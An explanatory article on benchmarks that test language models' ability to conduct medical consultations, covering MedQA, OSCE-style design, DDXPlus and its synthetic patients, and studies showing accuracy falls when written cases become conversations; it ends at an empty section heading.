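# Benchmarks for language models that talk with patients: design, scoring and validity

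## What a medical consultation demands and how a benchmark imitates one

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes answers to written requests. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people ask them about rashes, chest pain and test results. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule for comparing models. Most established medical benchmarks test what a model knows. A smaller, newer group tests whether a model can conduct a consultation, which means finding out what is wrong with someone who has so far mentioned only one symptom.

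### The stages of a consultation

A consultation begins with a complaint, the patient's own account of the problem. This account is usually incomplete, because patients do not know which of their symptoms matter. The doctor then takes a history, asking about the symptoms, past illnesses, medicines, family and habits. Next, the doctor gathers findings that do not depend on the patient's word. *Towards Automatic Evaluation for LLMs' Clinical Capabilities* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides these into vital signs (such as temperature and blood pressure), physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging. The doctor uses all this information to form a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of diseases that could explain the facts so far. The consultation ends with a treatment or a disposition, the recommended next step, which can range from self-care to calling an ambulance.

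In practice, doctors follow this order loosely. A doctor often has a few diseases in mind after the patient's first sentence and chooses the next question based on those guesses. After a surprising test result, the doctor goes back to the history. Each question and test takes time or money, and the doctor has to judge when there is enough information, because stopping too early may mean missing the disease and going on too long means ordering scans the patient did not need.

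### Licensing questions: MedQA

MedQA, probably the best-known medical benchmark, leaves out most of this. Its questions come from medical licensing examinations in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020, *What Disease does this Patient Have?*). The English part has 12,723 four-option multiple-choice questions. When the team checked a sample of 100 US questions, 98 described a patient and then asked for the likely diagnosis, the best treatment or something similar. A written case like this, which gives all the relevant facts at once, is called a vignette.

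One of the printed examples describes a 27-year-old man with pain on urination. The vignette gives his temperature, the results of a physical examination, and a urine test that found white blood cells but no bacterial growth. He and his girlfriend always use condoms, but "when asked about recent travel", he admits to unprotected sex with someone else on a trip to Cancún. The correct option is chlamydia. The vignette already includes the man's answer to the decisive question, so the model does not have to ask it.

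In 2020 the best system scored 36.7% on the US questions, where guessing gives 25%. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026 for *From Small to Large*, and the top two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, each scored 94.7%, compared with 87% for human experts. Vals AI has archived its *MedQA* leaderboard and stopped testing new models because almost all of them score above 95% on its version, which adds questions with racial stereotypes written into them.

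These high scores call for some caution because the questions are public and models may have seen them in training. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that 49 of 56 medical benchmarks did nothing about that risk. Memorization does not seem to explain most of the result, though. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and had them reconstruct the question. The strongest models could do this for about a quarter of the questions, and every model got most of its right answers on questions it could not reconstruct.

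The answer options matter more, and doctors don't have them in a real consultation. When the same researchers removed the options, the mean accuracy of twelve models, pooled across MedQA and two similar question sets, fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of that fall may be an artefact, since a question that ends with "which of the following" can have several defensible answers without the list.

MedQA is a static benchmark, in which the model answers from a fixed text and cannot ask for more information. Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024) object in *AgentClinic* that clinical work is a series of decisions under uncertainty, whereas a vignette supplies the necessary information upfront. A model can score 95% without choosing a question, interpreting an answer like "it sort of comes and goes", or deciding whether it knows enough to stop asking and answer. If it doesn't know enough, it should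 abstain, which in this field means declining to answer yet because the information is insufficient.

### Patient actors and the OSCE

Medical schools faced the same difficulty with human students decades ago. In the traditional bedside examination, a student saw one long case and a few short ones, so the result depended heavily on which patients happened to be on the ward. Gleeson (2026) recalls in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins* that these examinations mostly tested physical examination skills and largely ignored history-taking. Gleeson helped design the replacement, the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). The University of Dundee held the first one in June 1977, taking more than 100 final-year students through circuits of 20 stations in one morning.

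*The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* (Rangiah, 2026) describes the modern form of the exam, in which candidates rotate through timed stations of 5 to 15 minutes. Some stations test a procedure or the reading of an X-ray. At others, the candidate meets a patient actor (medical schools say "standardized patient") trained to play one case, with the same medical history and emotional reactions for every candidate. An examiner scores the performance against a checklist of expected actions, gives it a global rating, or does both. The exam needs many stations because a candidate's performance with one patient predicts performance with another rather poorly, which is also a good reason for a benchmark to include many cases.

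OSCEs are expensive, and what they show has long been disputed. Rangiah reports the criticism that good performance in a short, artificial encounter may not carry over to a real clinic, and South Africa's specialist colleges now also require assessment in the workplace. In the United States, according to Gleeson, the organisers of the licensing examination permanently dropped their own version of the OSCE, twelve encounters of 15 minutes each, after the pandemic. The same examination supplies MedQA's English questions. Because an OSCE is itself an imitation of a consultation, the doubts about it also apply to a benchmark that imitates it.

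### The parts of an interactive benchmark

In an interactive benchmark, the information the model gets depends on the questions it asks and the tests it orders. The design resembles an OSCE station with software in place of the people. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example with all the usual parts.

The simulated consultation is built around a hidden case record, which holds the facts about the patient. Clinicians wrote or approved 333 of these records for KlinikeBench. Liu and colleagues explain that hospital files, though easier to copy, work badly because a real patient has had only some of the possible tests, and the consultation breaks down if the model orders one the patient never had. Their clinicians wrote complete fictional records instead.

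The language model under test, here called the doctor model, plays the clinician. It talks with a patient simulator, a program (usually another language model) that answers from the hidden record. A turn limit or a stopping rule ends the encounter. KlinikeBench allows 32 turns, and each question or test order uses one. If the doctor model has not recorded a diagnosis when the turns run out, the software prompts it for one.

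Finally, the grader compares the encounter with a scoring key that the doctor model cannot see. A simple program can check some items, such as whether the doctor model ordered a particular blood test. Others need judgement, and researchers often use a language model, called a model grader, to score them. The model grader may use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for marking a response or a whole consultation.

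Benchmarks emphasize different stages of the consultation. DDXPlus focuses on collecting symptoms and ranking diseases, MediQ on deciding whether to ask another question or answer, and AgentClinic on ordering tests before making a diagnosis.

An invented case, loosely modelled on the MedQA example, shows how the parts fit together.

| Fact in the case record | Who holds it at the start | What brings it out |
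|---|---|---|
| Man of 26, burning on urination for three days | Everyone, including the doctor model | Nothing: it is the opening complaint |
| Urine infection two years ago, cured with antibiotics | Patient simulator | A question about earlier episodes |
| Regular girlfriend | Patient simulator | A question about his sex life |
| Unprotected sex with a new partner three weeks ago | Patient simulator | A question about new or recent partners |
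| Urine dipstick: signs of white blood cells | Test results file | An order for a urine test |
| Chlamydia test: positive | Test results file | An order for that test |
| Correct diagnosis: chlamydia | Grader | Nothing: the doctor model never sees it |

Suppose that one doctor model asks the patient whether he has had anything like this before. The simulator replies that he has, and that antibiotics cleared it up. The model orders a dipstick test, which shows signs of white blood cells, and records a bacterial urine infection. Another doctor model starts from the same complaint but asks about new partners. The simulator mentions the encounter three weeks ago, and the model orders a chlamydia test and records chlamydia. The simulator answered truthfully both times, and the first model's wrong diagnosis fits every fact it had collected. That model might well have got the case right if it had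 been given the whole record as a vignette.

The wording of the doctor model's questions also matters. If it asks only whether the patient is sexually active, the simulator could reply "yes, with my girlfriend", which is true but unhelpful unless the doctor model asks a follow-up question.

A third model might guess chlamydia from the opening complaint alone, and a grader that checked only the diagnosis would give it full marks. Fang and colleagues therefore score the process as well. To pass a KlinikeBench task, the doctor model must get the diagnosis right, use every required tool, respect the limits on its actions and raise every topic on a "must-ask" list. Information that the patient volunteers does not count as asked. Claude Opus 5 did best of 31 models, but it passed only 29.4% of the tasks despite getting 90.7% of the diagnoses right. The shortfall came mostly from tests and other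 actions rather than from questions. Opus 5 covered 89.9% of the must-ask topics on average, but it completed all the required tool uses in only 44.1% of the cases. How worrying that is depends on whether each case has the right requirements, since experienced doctors may reasonably differ over which tests a patient needs.

### Long conversations that are not interactive

Some medical benchmarks use dialogue but are not interactive. The model receives a transcript of a past conversation, often a long one, and writes the next reply. Fang and colleagues put HealthBench Professional, which draws on clinicians' chats, in this "next reply" category. Such a test can show whether a model keeps track of what a patient said twenty messages ago, which is difficult for models. In *MedMT-Bench* (2026), a test of memory and understanding in long medical conversations, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting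 gave a satisfactory answer about 60% of the time.

But someone else asked the earlier questions in a transcript. If the man with the burning urine has already told a human doctor about his new partner, the model gets that fact whether or not it would have asked. If the model replies with an excellent question, a grader can give it credit, but the model never gets an answer. However long the transcript, the benchmark is static under the definition above. A practical way to tell is to check whether two models that ask different questions then receive different information.

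### Construct validity and predictive validity

Interaction makes a test look more like a consultation, but that resemblance is weak evidence that the test measures the skills a consultation demands. Psychologists have long studied this problem in their own tests, and *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies their concepts to medical benchmarks.

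Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or condition it is meant to measure. For example, the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire, can't measure depression as directly as a thermometer measures temperature, so its users have to check whether the scores track depression. A questionnaire with many items on sleep and appetite and none on low mood would have low construct validity, because someone with only insomnia could get a high score. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles, warns that a high score on a benchmark with low construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. MedQA is a plausible measure of medical knowledge but a much less plausible measure of the ability to consult, since it contains no consultations.

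Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts results in actual use. Researchers have checked whether answers to the Beck inventory's item on suicide are associated with later suicide attempts and deaths. The corresponding check for a consultation benchmark is whether models with higher scores do better with real patients. Good prediction is evidence of construct validity but not proof, because a test can predict an outcome for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to measure.

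Alaa and colleagues tried a check of this sort on MedQA. They matched each question with ten physicians' notes from a large hospital in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the plan for the patient. They then calculated

α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the MedQA question),

which would be close to 1 if success on the exam question guaranteed success on the matching patients. GPT-4 answered 71% of the MedQA questions correctly and 28% of the real cases, with an α of 0.29, so getting the exam question right improved its odds on the matching cases hardly at all. For the seven models in the comparison, α exceeded overall accuracy on real cases by between 1 and 14 percentage points. The researchers call this little improvement, which is fair for GPT-4 and a bit harsh for the models at the upper end.

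These models predate 2025 and their scores are out of date, although the 2026 results without answer options suggest that the exam format still inflates scores. The experiment also has weaknesses. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, and two cases that share a diagnosis may have little else in common. The models also read notes that a physician had already written, so the experiment compared their performance on exam questions and hospital records but did not test how they would have done in conversation with the patients.

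## Collecting symptoms and ranking diseases: DDXPlus

DDXPlus tests whether a program can take a patient's history and turn it into a differential diagnosis. The dataset came out in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and was designed for small, specially trained programs. Researchers now use it on language models too, because it is free and very large and has an answer key for every patient. But another diagnostic program generated much of that key, which limits what a score can mean.

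### What earlier datasets lacked

*DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) provides data for programs that question patients online before a doctor takes over. SymCAT, an existing symptom database, had only yes/no symptoms, so a program had to locate a pain by asking about the arm, then the ankle, and so on. Two other datasets, DX and Muzhi, came from medical conversations, so they showed whether a patient had a fever only if someone had mentioned it. None of the three included a differential diagnosis, so researchers trained their programs to name a single disease.

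One sample patient shows why that is a problem. She is 79, smokes, and has chronic lung disease and a stabbing chest pain. Her symptoms get worse with exertion. The cause is a spontaneous pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which she has had before. Her reference differential puts unstable angina, a heart condition, first at 26%, and the pneumothorax last of seven at 6%. A doctor who reviewed the case said a program trained only to find the true disease would leave out key questions about her heart. She would have answered "no", but a doctor would still want them asked.

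The dataset has about 1.3 million synthetic patients and covers 49 diseases, 110 symptoms and 113 antecedents (medical history and risk factors). Of these 223 pieces of evidence, 208 are yes/no, and the rest allow answers such as a pain score or a list of painful places. An average patient has about ten symptoms and three antecedents.

### How the team generated the patients

The raw material came from Dialogue Health Technologies, a telemedicine company. Its medical knowledge base draws on more than 20,000 papers and covers 440 diseases. Fansi Tchango and colleagues took from it how common each disease is by age, sex and region, and how often each symptom occurs in people who have the disease. They then built each patient in stages, following the formula

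p(age, sex, region, disease, evidence) = p(age, sex, region) × p(disease | age, sex, region) × p(evidence | disease, age, sex).

Age and sex follow census figures for New York State. The region is North America by default, but a quarter of patients get a randomly chosen region to represent recent travel. The program then draws a disease according to its incidence, the rate of new cases. The team capped these rates at 100% and raised those below 10% to 10%. A disease that people catch twice a year on average (200%) is 2,000 times as common as one that affects one person in a thousand each year (0.1%), but after this adjustment it is ten times as common in the dataset.

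Next come the symptoms and antecedents. The knowledge base gives the probability of each one but rarely says which occur together, so the team assumed conditional independence:

p(evidence | disease, age, sex) = the product of p(e | disease, age, sex) over each piece of evidence e.

Once the program has set the patient's disease, age and sex, whether it gives the patient a fever doesn't depend on whether it gives them chills. The exceptions are follow-up details, such as the location of a pain, which depend on the patient having the symptom they describe.

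In the last stage, the team produced each patient's differential with the telemedicine company's rule-based diagnostic system, which was already in commercial use and works by asking questions and ranking diseases. They gave the system all of a patient's evidence at once and answered "no" to anything else it asked. They discarded the patient if the system had not finished after 30 turns or if its differential left out the true disease. They deleted any diseases outside the chosen 49 and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

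### A small example of the independence assumption

Bayes' rule turns such probabilities into a ranking. Each disease gets a weight equal to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence given that disease. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the final probabilities.

Take an invented clinic where 80% of coughing patients have bronchitis and 20% have pneumonia. Fever occurs in 30% of the bronchitis patients and 80% of the pneumonia patients, and so do chills. If a patient has both and the two symptoms are independent, the weights are

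- bronchitis: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072
- pneumonia: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128

and pneumonia comes first, with 0.128 / 0.200 = 64%.

But chills usually come with fever. Suppose that 90% of patients with a fever also have chills, whichever disease they have, while the overall frequency of each symptom stays the same. Chills then say almost nothing that the fever has not already said:

- bronchitis: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.216
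- pneumonia: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144

Bronchitis now leads with 60%. The independent calculation counted what was nearly one clue as two and reversed the ranking.

The independent calculation would be right within DDXPlus, because the team generated the patients under the same assumption. The error appears when a program trained on those patients is used on real people. The assumption also produces some odd patients. With the invented figures, 21% of synthetic bronchitis patients would have a fever without chills, compared with 3% of real ones.

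### Metrics and first results

The metrics cover the questioning as well as the final list. Fansi Tchango and colleagues define them as follows, after removing diseases with a probability of 1% or less from both lists:

- Interaction length is the average number of pieces of evidence that the program asks about, counting the opening complaint.
- Positive evidence recall is the share of the patient's actual symptoms and antecedents that the program uncovers.
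- Differential recall is the share of the reference differential that appears in the program's list, and differential precision is the share of the program's list that appears in the reference. F1 combines the two.
- Ground-truth accuracy is the share of patients whose true disease is anywhere in the program's list. A stricter version counts only the top place.

The team adapted two existing systems. AARLC learns which question to ask next by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. BASD learns from partly hidden records to ask for a missing piece of evidence. The team trained each system twice, once to predict the true disease and once to predict the differential. *DDXPlus* gives these averages over three runs, in percent except for length:

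| System and training target | Interaction length | Evidence recall | Differential recall | Differential precision | Differential F1 | True disease ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AARLC, disease | 6.7 | 32.8 | 22.0 | 99.2 | 31.3 | 99.2 |
| AARLC, differential | 25.8 | 54.6 | 97.7 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 75.4 |
| BASD, disease | 18.0 | 88.5 | 21.9 | 99.4 | 31.3 | 97.2 |
| BASD, differential | 17.9 | 88.2 | 85.0 | 88.3 | 83.7 | 67.7 |

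Training on the differential made the lists much better. The drop in the last column is expected, because the reference differential puts the true disease first for only a little over 70% of patients. The true disease was somewhere on the list at least 98.8% of the time in all four versions.

The AARLC system trained on the disease named the right disease for 99% of patients after uncovering only a third of their evidence. In a follow-up, *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning*, Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues (2022) also tested BED, a method based on Bayes' rule that needs no training. It got 99.5% right with under six pieces of evidence. Evidently a few pieces of evidence are enough to tell 49 synthetic diseases apart, so accuracy on the true disease is a poor measure of how thoroughly a program takes a history.

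The differential score also doesn't measure whether the system asked enough questions to support its list. For the woman with the collapsed lung, the BASD system trained on the differential listed exactly the seven reference diseases, so its precision and recall were both 100%. A doctor who read the exchange found the differential good but wanted more questions to support it. All nine of the system's questions were about things the patient did have, and the metrics give no credit for a useful question that gets the answer "no". Fansi Tchango and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a measure for such questions to future work.

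### What agreement with the reference differential means

A high differential score means that a program agrees with the company's rule-based system. The team used that system because no public dataset had differentials and it was impractical to have doctors write 1.3 million of them. In earlier clinical testing, doctors had rated the histories the system took from real patients and compared its differentials with those of a clinician who hadn't seen its questions. Fansi Tchango and colleagues describe this comparison but don't report how often the system and the clinician agreed.

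Without that figure it is hard to say how good a perfect score would be. One sample patient, a 66-year-old woman in North America, has a fever, a sore throat and a cough after contact with someone who had similar symptoms. Her reference differential starts with a cold and influenza but also includes tuberculosis at 12% and Chagas disease at 6%. Chagas is a parasitic infection found mainly in Latin America, so a doctor might reasonably leave it out, but doing that would lower the doctor's recall under these metrics. The team explains such lists by saying that the dataset leans towards dangerous diseases because it was made for acute care, where a doctor wants to exclude them.

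A program that trains on these differentials can learn the system's patterns. Alam, Raff and colleagues (2023) did this in *DDxT* with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Given all the evidence at once, it reached a differential F1 of 94.7% and identified the true disease 99.98% of the time. The researchers state that they assume the data are faithful. Their result shows that the reference differentials are consistent enough to imitate, but not that they are medically correct. A language model that has never trained on the dataset has had no chance to learn these patterns, and it loses marks whenever it disagrees with the reference, even when its answer is better.

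DDXPlus discards patients whose true disease the rule-based system left out, so every remaining patient is one whom an existing program got at least partly right. This makes the test easier, but it is difficult to measure by how much. The team reasoned that either the system had failed or the patient had too little evidence pointing to the disease. Both are fair reasons to remove a training example, but in a test the second group would include people with unusual or sparse symptoms, whom a doctor might also miss.

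The altered disease rates are easier to defend. Without the upper limit, three conditions (colds, viral sore throats and anaemia) would have made up more than half of the patients, and without the lower limit the rarest diseases would hardly have appeared. A balanced set is better for checking whether a program can recognize each disease, but worse for estimating accuracy in a clinic, where most coughs are colds and a program that suspects rare diseases too readily would do badly. The team also lacked complete incidence figures for eight diseases and instead used prevalence, the share of people who have the disease at a given time, which they call a major limitation.

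The most obvious limit of DDXPlus is its coverage, and any claim about real use depends partly on whether a benchmark covers the cases people actually bring. Its 49 diseases all come from one group of complaints (cough, sore throat and breathing problems), and the team left the rest of the 440 diseases for later. This changes the task even for a patient with a cough, because a program needs fewer questions to separate only 49 candidates. In the follow-up study, a doctor reviewed 20 consultations by the team's newer system, CASANDE, which had a differential F1 of 94.2%. He found the evidence it collected helpful but could not definitively judge its predictions, since he would have considered diseases outside the 49. Fansi Tchango and colleagues add that results on synthetic patients may not extend to real ones.

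The questioning is also artificial, because the program picks each question from a fixed list and always gets an accurate answer. DDXPlus therefore does not test open-ended questioning, in which a doctor model has to think of and word its own questions.

### Language models and near misses: H-DDx

Language models do well at finding the single true disease. In *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), GPT-4o had a diagnosis accuracy of 91.6% on DDXPlus, Claude Sonnet 4 had 94.6% and the newer medical model Baichuan-M3 had 89.9%. These scores are so high and so close that the original task no longer separates models well, and recent studies use the records for other purposes. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) tests how models combine clues by taking eight pieces of evidence from each of 500 DDXPlus cases and rerunning the diagnosis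 with 255 different subsets per case. This experiment needs records like those in DDXPlus, where the facts are separate and labelled.

*H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scores a diagnosis by how close it is to the correct one. If a patient has influenza, another respiratory infection is a closer answer than migraine, but ordinary accuracy gives both zero. H-DDx measures closeness with ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, which sorts conditions into chapters, sections, categories and subcategories. Software first converts each diagnosis into an ICD-10 code. On 101 diagnoses that clinicians had coded by hand, the software assigned the same code 93.1% of the time.

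The scoring program then adds every parent of each code, up to the chapter. If C is the expanded reference differential and Ĉ the model's expanded list, then for each patient

precision = |C ∩ Ĉ| / |Ĉ| and recall = |C ∩ Ĉ| / |C|.

The final score, HDF1, is the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The team tested 22 models on 730 DDXPlus cases. For each case, the models saw the complaint and history all at once and gave five diagnoses, so this is a static use of the data.

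Claude Sonnet 4 came first on both measures. It included the true disease among its five diagnoses in 83.9% of cases, but its HDF1 was only 0.367. MediPhi, a small model with medical training, ranked 20th on ordinary accuracy but second on HDF1. Lim and colleagues conclude that ordinary accuracy undervalues specialized models whose lists stay in the right medical area.

One of their own cases gives some reason for doubt. A 48-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis has bronchiectasis, a lasting widening of the airways. GPT-4o named it and MediPhi did not, yet MediPhi scored higher. The reference differential expands to 13 codes. MediPhi's list expands to 15, of which 8 match, so its F1 for this patient is 2 × 8 / (15 + 13) = 0.571. GPT-4o's expands to 16, of which 3 match, so its F1 is 2 × 3 / (16 + 13) = 0.207. MediPhi's matches came from bronchitis, tuberculosis and lung cancer, all of which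 are on the reference list. Pneumonia, its one real near miss, added nothing because bronchitis had already matched the respiratory chapter.

So MediPhi ranked first here mainly because its output agreed with the rule-based system's. The two rankings differ in the right answer they use (one disease or the whole differential) and in whether they give partial credit, and the change of answer may explain much of MediPhi's rise. Second and tenth place are also only about 0.02 apart in HDF1, so a small gain can move a model many places. Partial credit for near misses is still sensible, but a fairer test of it would score the same list against the same reference with and without the hierarchy. All 22 models date from 2025 or earlier.

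### Patients with several conditions: CLIMB

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, released in September 2026) is the newest use of the data. It merges DDXPlus records into patients with one to four simultaneous conditions. The correct answer is the set of diseases used to build the patient, so scoring doesn't depend on the reference differential, which another program produced.

To build a patient, their software draws a first disease according to its frequency in DDXPlus, then adds others, favouring those that tend to occur with the ones already chosen. DDXPlus patients have only one disease each, so the researchers had a language model estimate these associations, and clinicians checked a list of impossible pairs. The software then takes one record per disease, matched for sex and similar in age, and combines the findings. It keeps every symptom in any of the records and the highest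 value on scales such as pain, and tries again if two answers conflict. Finally, it adds one or two unrelated complaints, because real patients have those too.

There are 800 such patients, 200 for each number of conditions, and another 800 built from ePOCT+, a decision algorithm for sick children. In the interactive version, the doctor model has up to 20 turns to question a patient simulator. It is given the list of candidate diseases but not how many the patient has. One score is exact recovery, the share of patients for whom the model names every condition and nothing else. The other is the Jaccard index, the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of different diseases in the model's answer and the true set combined. If a patient has pneumonia and anaemia and the model answers pneumonia and bronchitis, the index is 1/3.

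No model recovered the exact set in more than 10% of conversations. The table compares exact recovery on the DDXPlus patients for the two strongest models and a logistic regression, a simple statistical program that the researchers trained on about 80,000 generated patients.

| Conditions | Statistical program, full record | GPT-5.6, full record | GPT-5.6, conversation | Gemini 3.8 Flash, full record | Gemini 3.8 Flash, conversation |
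|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 30% | 27% | 76% | 22% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 10% | 6% | 23% | 8% |
| 3 | 79.5% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | 79.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Scores for patients with one condition are much lower than the 90% accuracies above, mostly because of the scoring. Models often found the condition but added others that the patient did not have. On the Jaccard index, which gives partial credit, GPT-5.6 averaged 0.46 with the full record and 0.29 in conversation.

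Kesmen and colleagues also examined how GPT-5.6 misses a second condition. In patients constructed to have two equally severe diseases, it found the disease causing the opening symptoms about twice as often as the other. When the opening included symptoms that both diseases share, it found the second disease in 51% of cases instead of 37%. Making GPT-5.6 continue to 20 questions hardly helped. It averaged 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions and 1.9 for those with four, and the extra questions mostly led to wrong diagnoses.

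The statistical program's results show that the records contain enough information to identify most of the sets. They do not show that a doctor could do it, because the program had learned from tens of thousands of patients generated by the same software. Doctors' scores on these records would be a better comparison. The researchers ran the language models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, partly to save money, so the models may do better in ordinary use. CLIMB also inherits some of DDXPlus's other weaknesses. Its disease frequencies come from the altered rates, its symptoms were generated under the independence assumption, and its source records include only patients whom the rule-based system did not miss.

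## Why accuracy falls when a written case becomes a conversation

Gemini 3.8 Flash did much worse on CLIMB when it had to question the patient than when it had the full record, and researchers keep finding falls like this. In *AutoMedic* (2025), which turned six sets of medical questions into conversations, every model scored lower in conversation than on the written questions. The usual measure is

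fall = accuracy on the written case − accuracy in conversation.

Poor questioning explains part of the drop in accuracy. But the written and conversational formats usually differ in other ways too, and the gap between their scores includes the effects of all these differences.

### CRAFT-MD and its formats

CRAFT-MD, which Shreya Johri and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, was an early attempt to present the same cases in different formats. According to Harvard Medical School, the team tested four models on 2,000 vignettes from primary care and 12 specialties. One language model played the patient, another graded the diagnosis, and human experts then reviewed the encounters. The tested models received cases as vignettes, as conversations of one or many turns, and as summaries of conversations, with and without answer options.

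All four models, including GPT-4, did well on exam-style questions but worse in conversation. They also did worse without answer options than with them, and worse in a back-and-forth exchange than when given a summary of one. Newer models have long since replaced them, so the study's design is now more useful than its scores.

Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, reran the method with GPT-4o, also an old model by now, on questions that neurosurgeons use for self-assessment. They added a third format, in which a second program supplied examination findings and test results on request. GPT-4o's accuracy on the 218 questions without images was:

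| Format | With answer options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette | 89.0% | 78.4% |
| Conversation with the patient only | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| Conversation with the patient, plus findings and tests | 67.4% | 61.8% |

Without answer options, GPT-4o lost 48 points in the patient-only conversation and regained 31 when it had a separate source of findings. About 73% of the questions contained such findings, but GPT-4o asked for them in only about 30% of cases in the patient-only version. The researchers also rewrote the instructions for both the doctor model and the patient, which may explain some of the recovery. Neurosurgery is an extreme case because so much depends on scans and neurological examinations.

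### MedRoundsQA

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind by number of models. It uses 1,387 cases from MedQA, the similar question set MedMCQA, and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. GPT-4o sorted the facts of each case into a record with 24 slots, such as the onset of symptoms, past diagnoses and tobacco use, and three resident physicians corrected the records.

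In the static test, the doctor model reads the record and names a diagnosis. In the interactive test, it has up to 20 turns with a patient simulator that answers from the same record. The doctor model starts with a short chart note containing the examination and test results, so it mainly has to find out the history. Neither test has answer options.

All fifteen models were less accurate in conversation than on written cases, by 13 to 39 percentage points. Kimi-K2.5 was the most accurate in both formats and fell from 72.0% to 41.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell the most, from 65.8% to 26.7%. Phi-4 fell the least, from 33.2% to 19.8%, but mainly because it started low. It kept about 60% of its accuracy on written cases, much the same proportion as Kimi-K2.5. None of the fifteen is among the strongest models of late 2026.

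Mohamed and colleagues also varied how the simulated patient talks while keeping the record the same. Accuracy rose by about 7 to 8 points across six levels of education, from a patient who cannot read to one with medical training. Broken English and a manual job lowered accuracy, while the patient's mood made less difference. The researchers see a risk that such systems would serve less educated people worse.

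That may well be right, but the simulated patients differ in more than their way of speaking. The instructions specify five to eight sentences at the highest level and typically one to three at the second lowest. The sample patient with medical training suggests two possible diagnoses, and the one who cannot read is unsure when the pain began. So a doctor model may get more facts and a starting diagnosis from the educated patient, and the 7 to 8 points probably include both effects.

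### Facts the model never asks for

To measure how much accuracy a model loses by asking the wrong questions, researchers can give it a better interviewer's transcript. Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues did this in *Hx2Dx* in November 2026, with 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor model starts from a one-sentence referral and has up to 50 turns to question the patient and order tests. The static version gives it everything it could have obtained in those turns. GLM 5.3 Flash was the best interviewer, so the researchers removed the diagnoses from its transcripts and had every other model diagnose the cases from them. The percentages below include partly correct diagnoses, which name the right category or mechanism of disease.

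| Doctor model | Full case | Its own conversation | GLM 5.3 Flash's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 23.6 | 48.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 21.9 | 45.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 25.7 | 44.9 |

The falls, 25 to 36 points, are about as large as those of most models in MedRoundsQA, although several of these models are newer. For Llama 4 Scout, the borrowed transcript recovers about 70% of the fall, which is strong evidence that its own questions were the main problem. (The transcripts included GLM's written readings of the medical images, so the other models also borrowed some interpretation.)

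GPT-6 Luna's result is harder to explain. It gained only 9 points from the transcripts and stayed 28 points below its score on the full case. Ravenda and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to case information that even GLM failed to obtain. This is plausible, but the same gap could appear if models read a long transcript less well than an orderly record, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

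Other evidence on missing questions is weaker. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026), successful consultations uncovered more of the record than failed ones, but an easy case could explain both the success and the fuller record. MedRoundsQA's counts are hard to interpret. The medical model HuatuoGPT uncovered 37% of the recorded facts by one count, but by a stricter count on 300 cases, it explicitly asked for no more than 1.3% of the facts in any category.

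### Facts the simulator withholds

A patient simulator can also have a fact and fail to give it when the doctor asks. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) illustrates this with a patient whose mother had a heart attack at 56. When the doctor asks about heart problems in the family, the simulated patient answers that there are none.

None of these studies made the comparison needed here, between an ordinary simulator and one whose answers someone has checked against the record, with the same doctor model. Mohamed and colleagues came closest by trying three language models as the patient on 100 cases, and GPT-4o's accuracy as the doctor stayed between 29% and 31%. But all three simulators had the same instructions, which tell the patient to answer "I am not sure" about any symptom missing from the record. A real patient would usually say no, which can rule out a disease.

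Such unhelpful answers may be common. In *GraphMed-LT* (2025), a simulator restricted to the patient's record could answer only 60% to 63% of the best system's questions. Many of the other questions may have asked for information missing from the record, so the unanswered share does not measure how often the simulator withheld facts it had.

There is some evidence that withholding isn't the main problem in MedRoundsQA. Three resident physicians questioned the same simulator about 60 difficult cases and got 48% right, compared with 27% for five of the models, and they needed about 7 turns instead of 12. They may simply have known more medicine, but the simulator evidently gave them enough information in many of these cases.

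### Facts the model obtains but uses poorly

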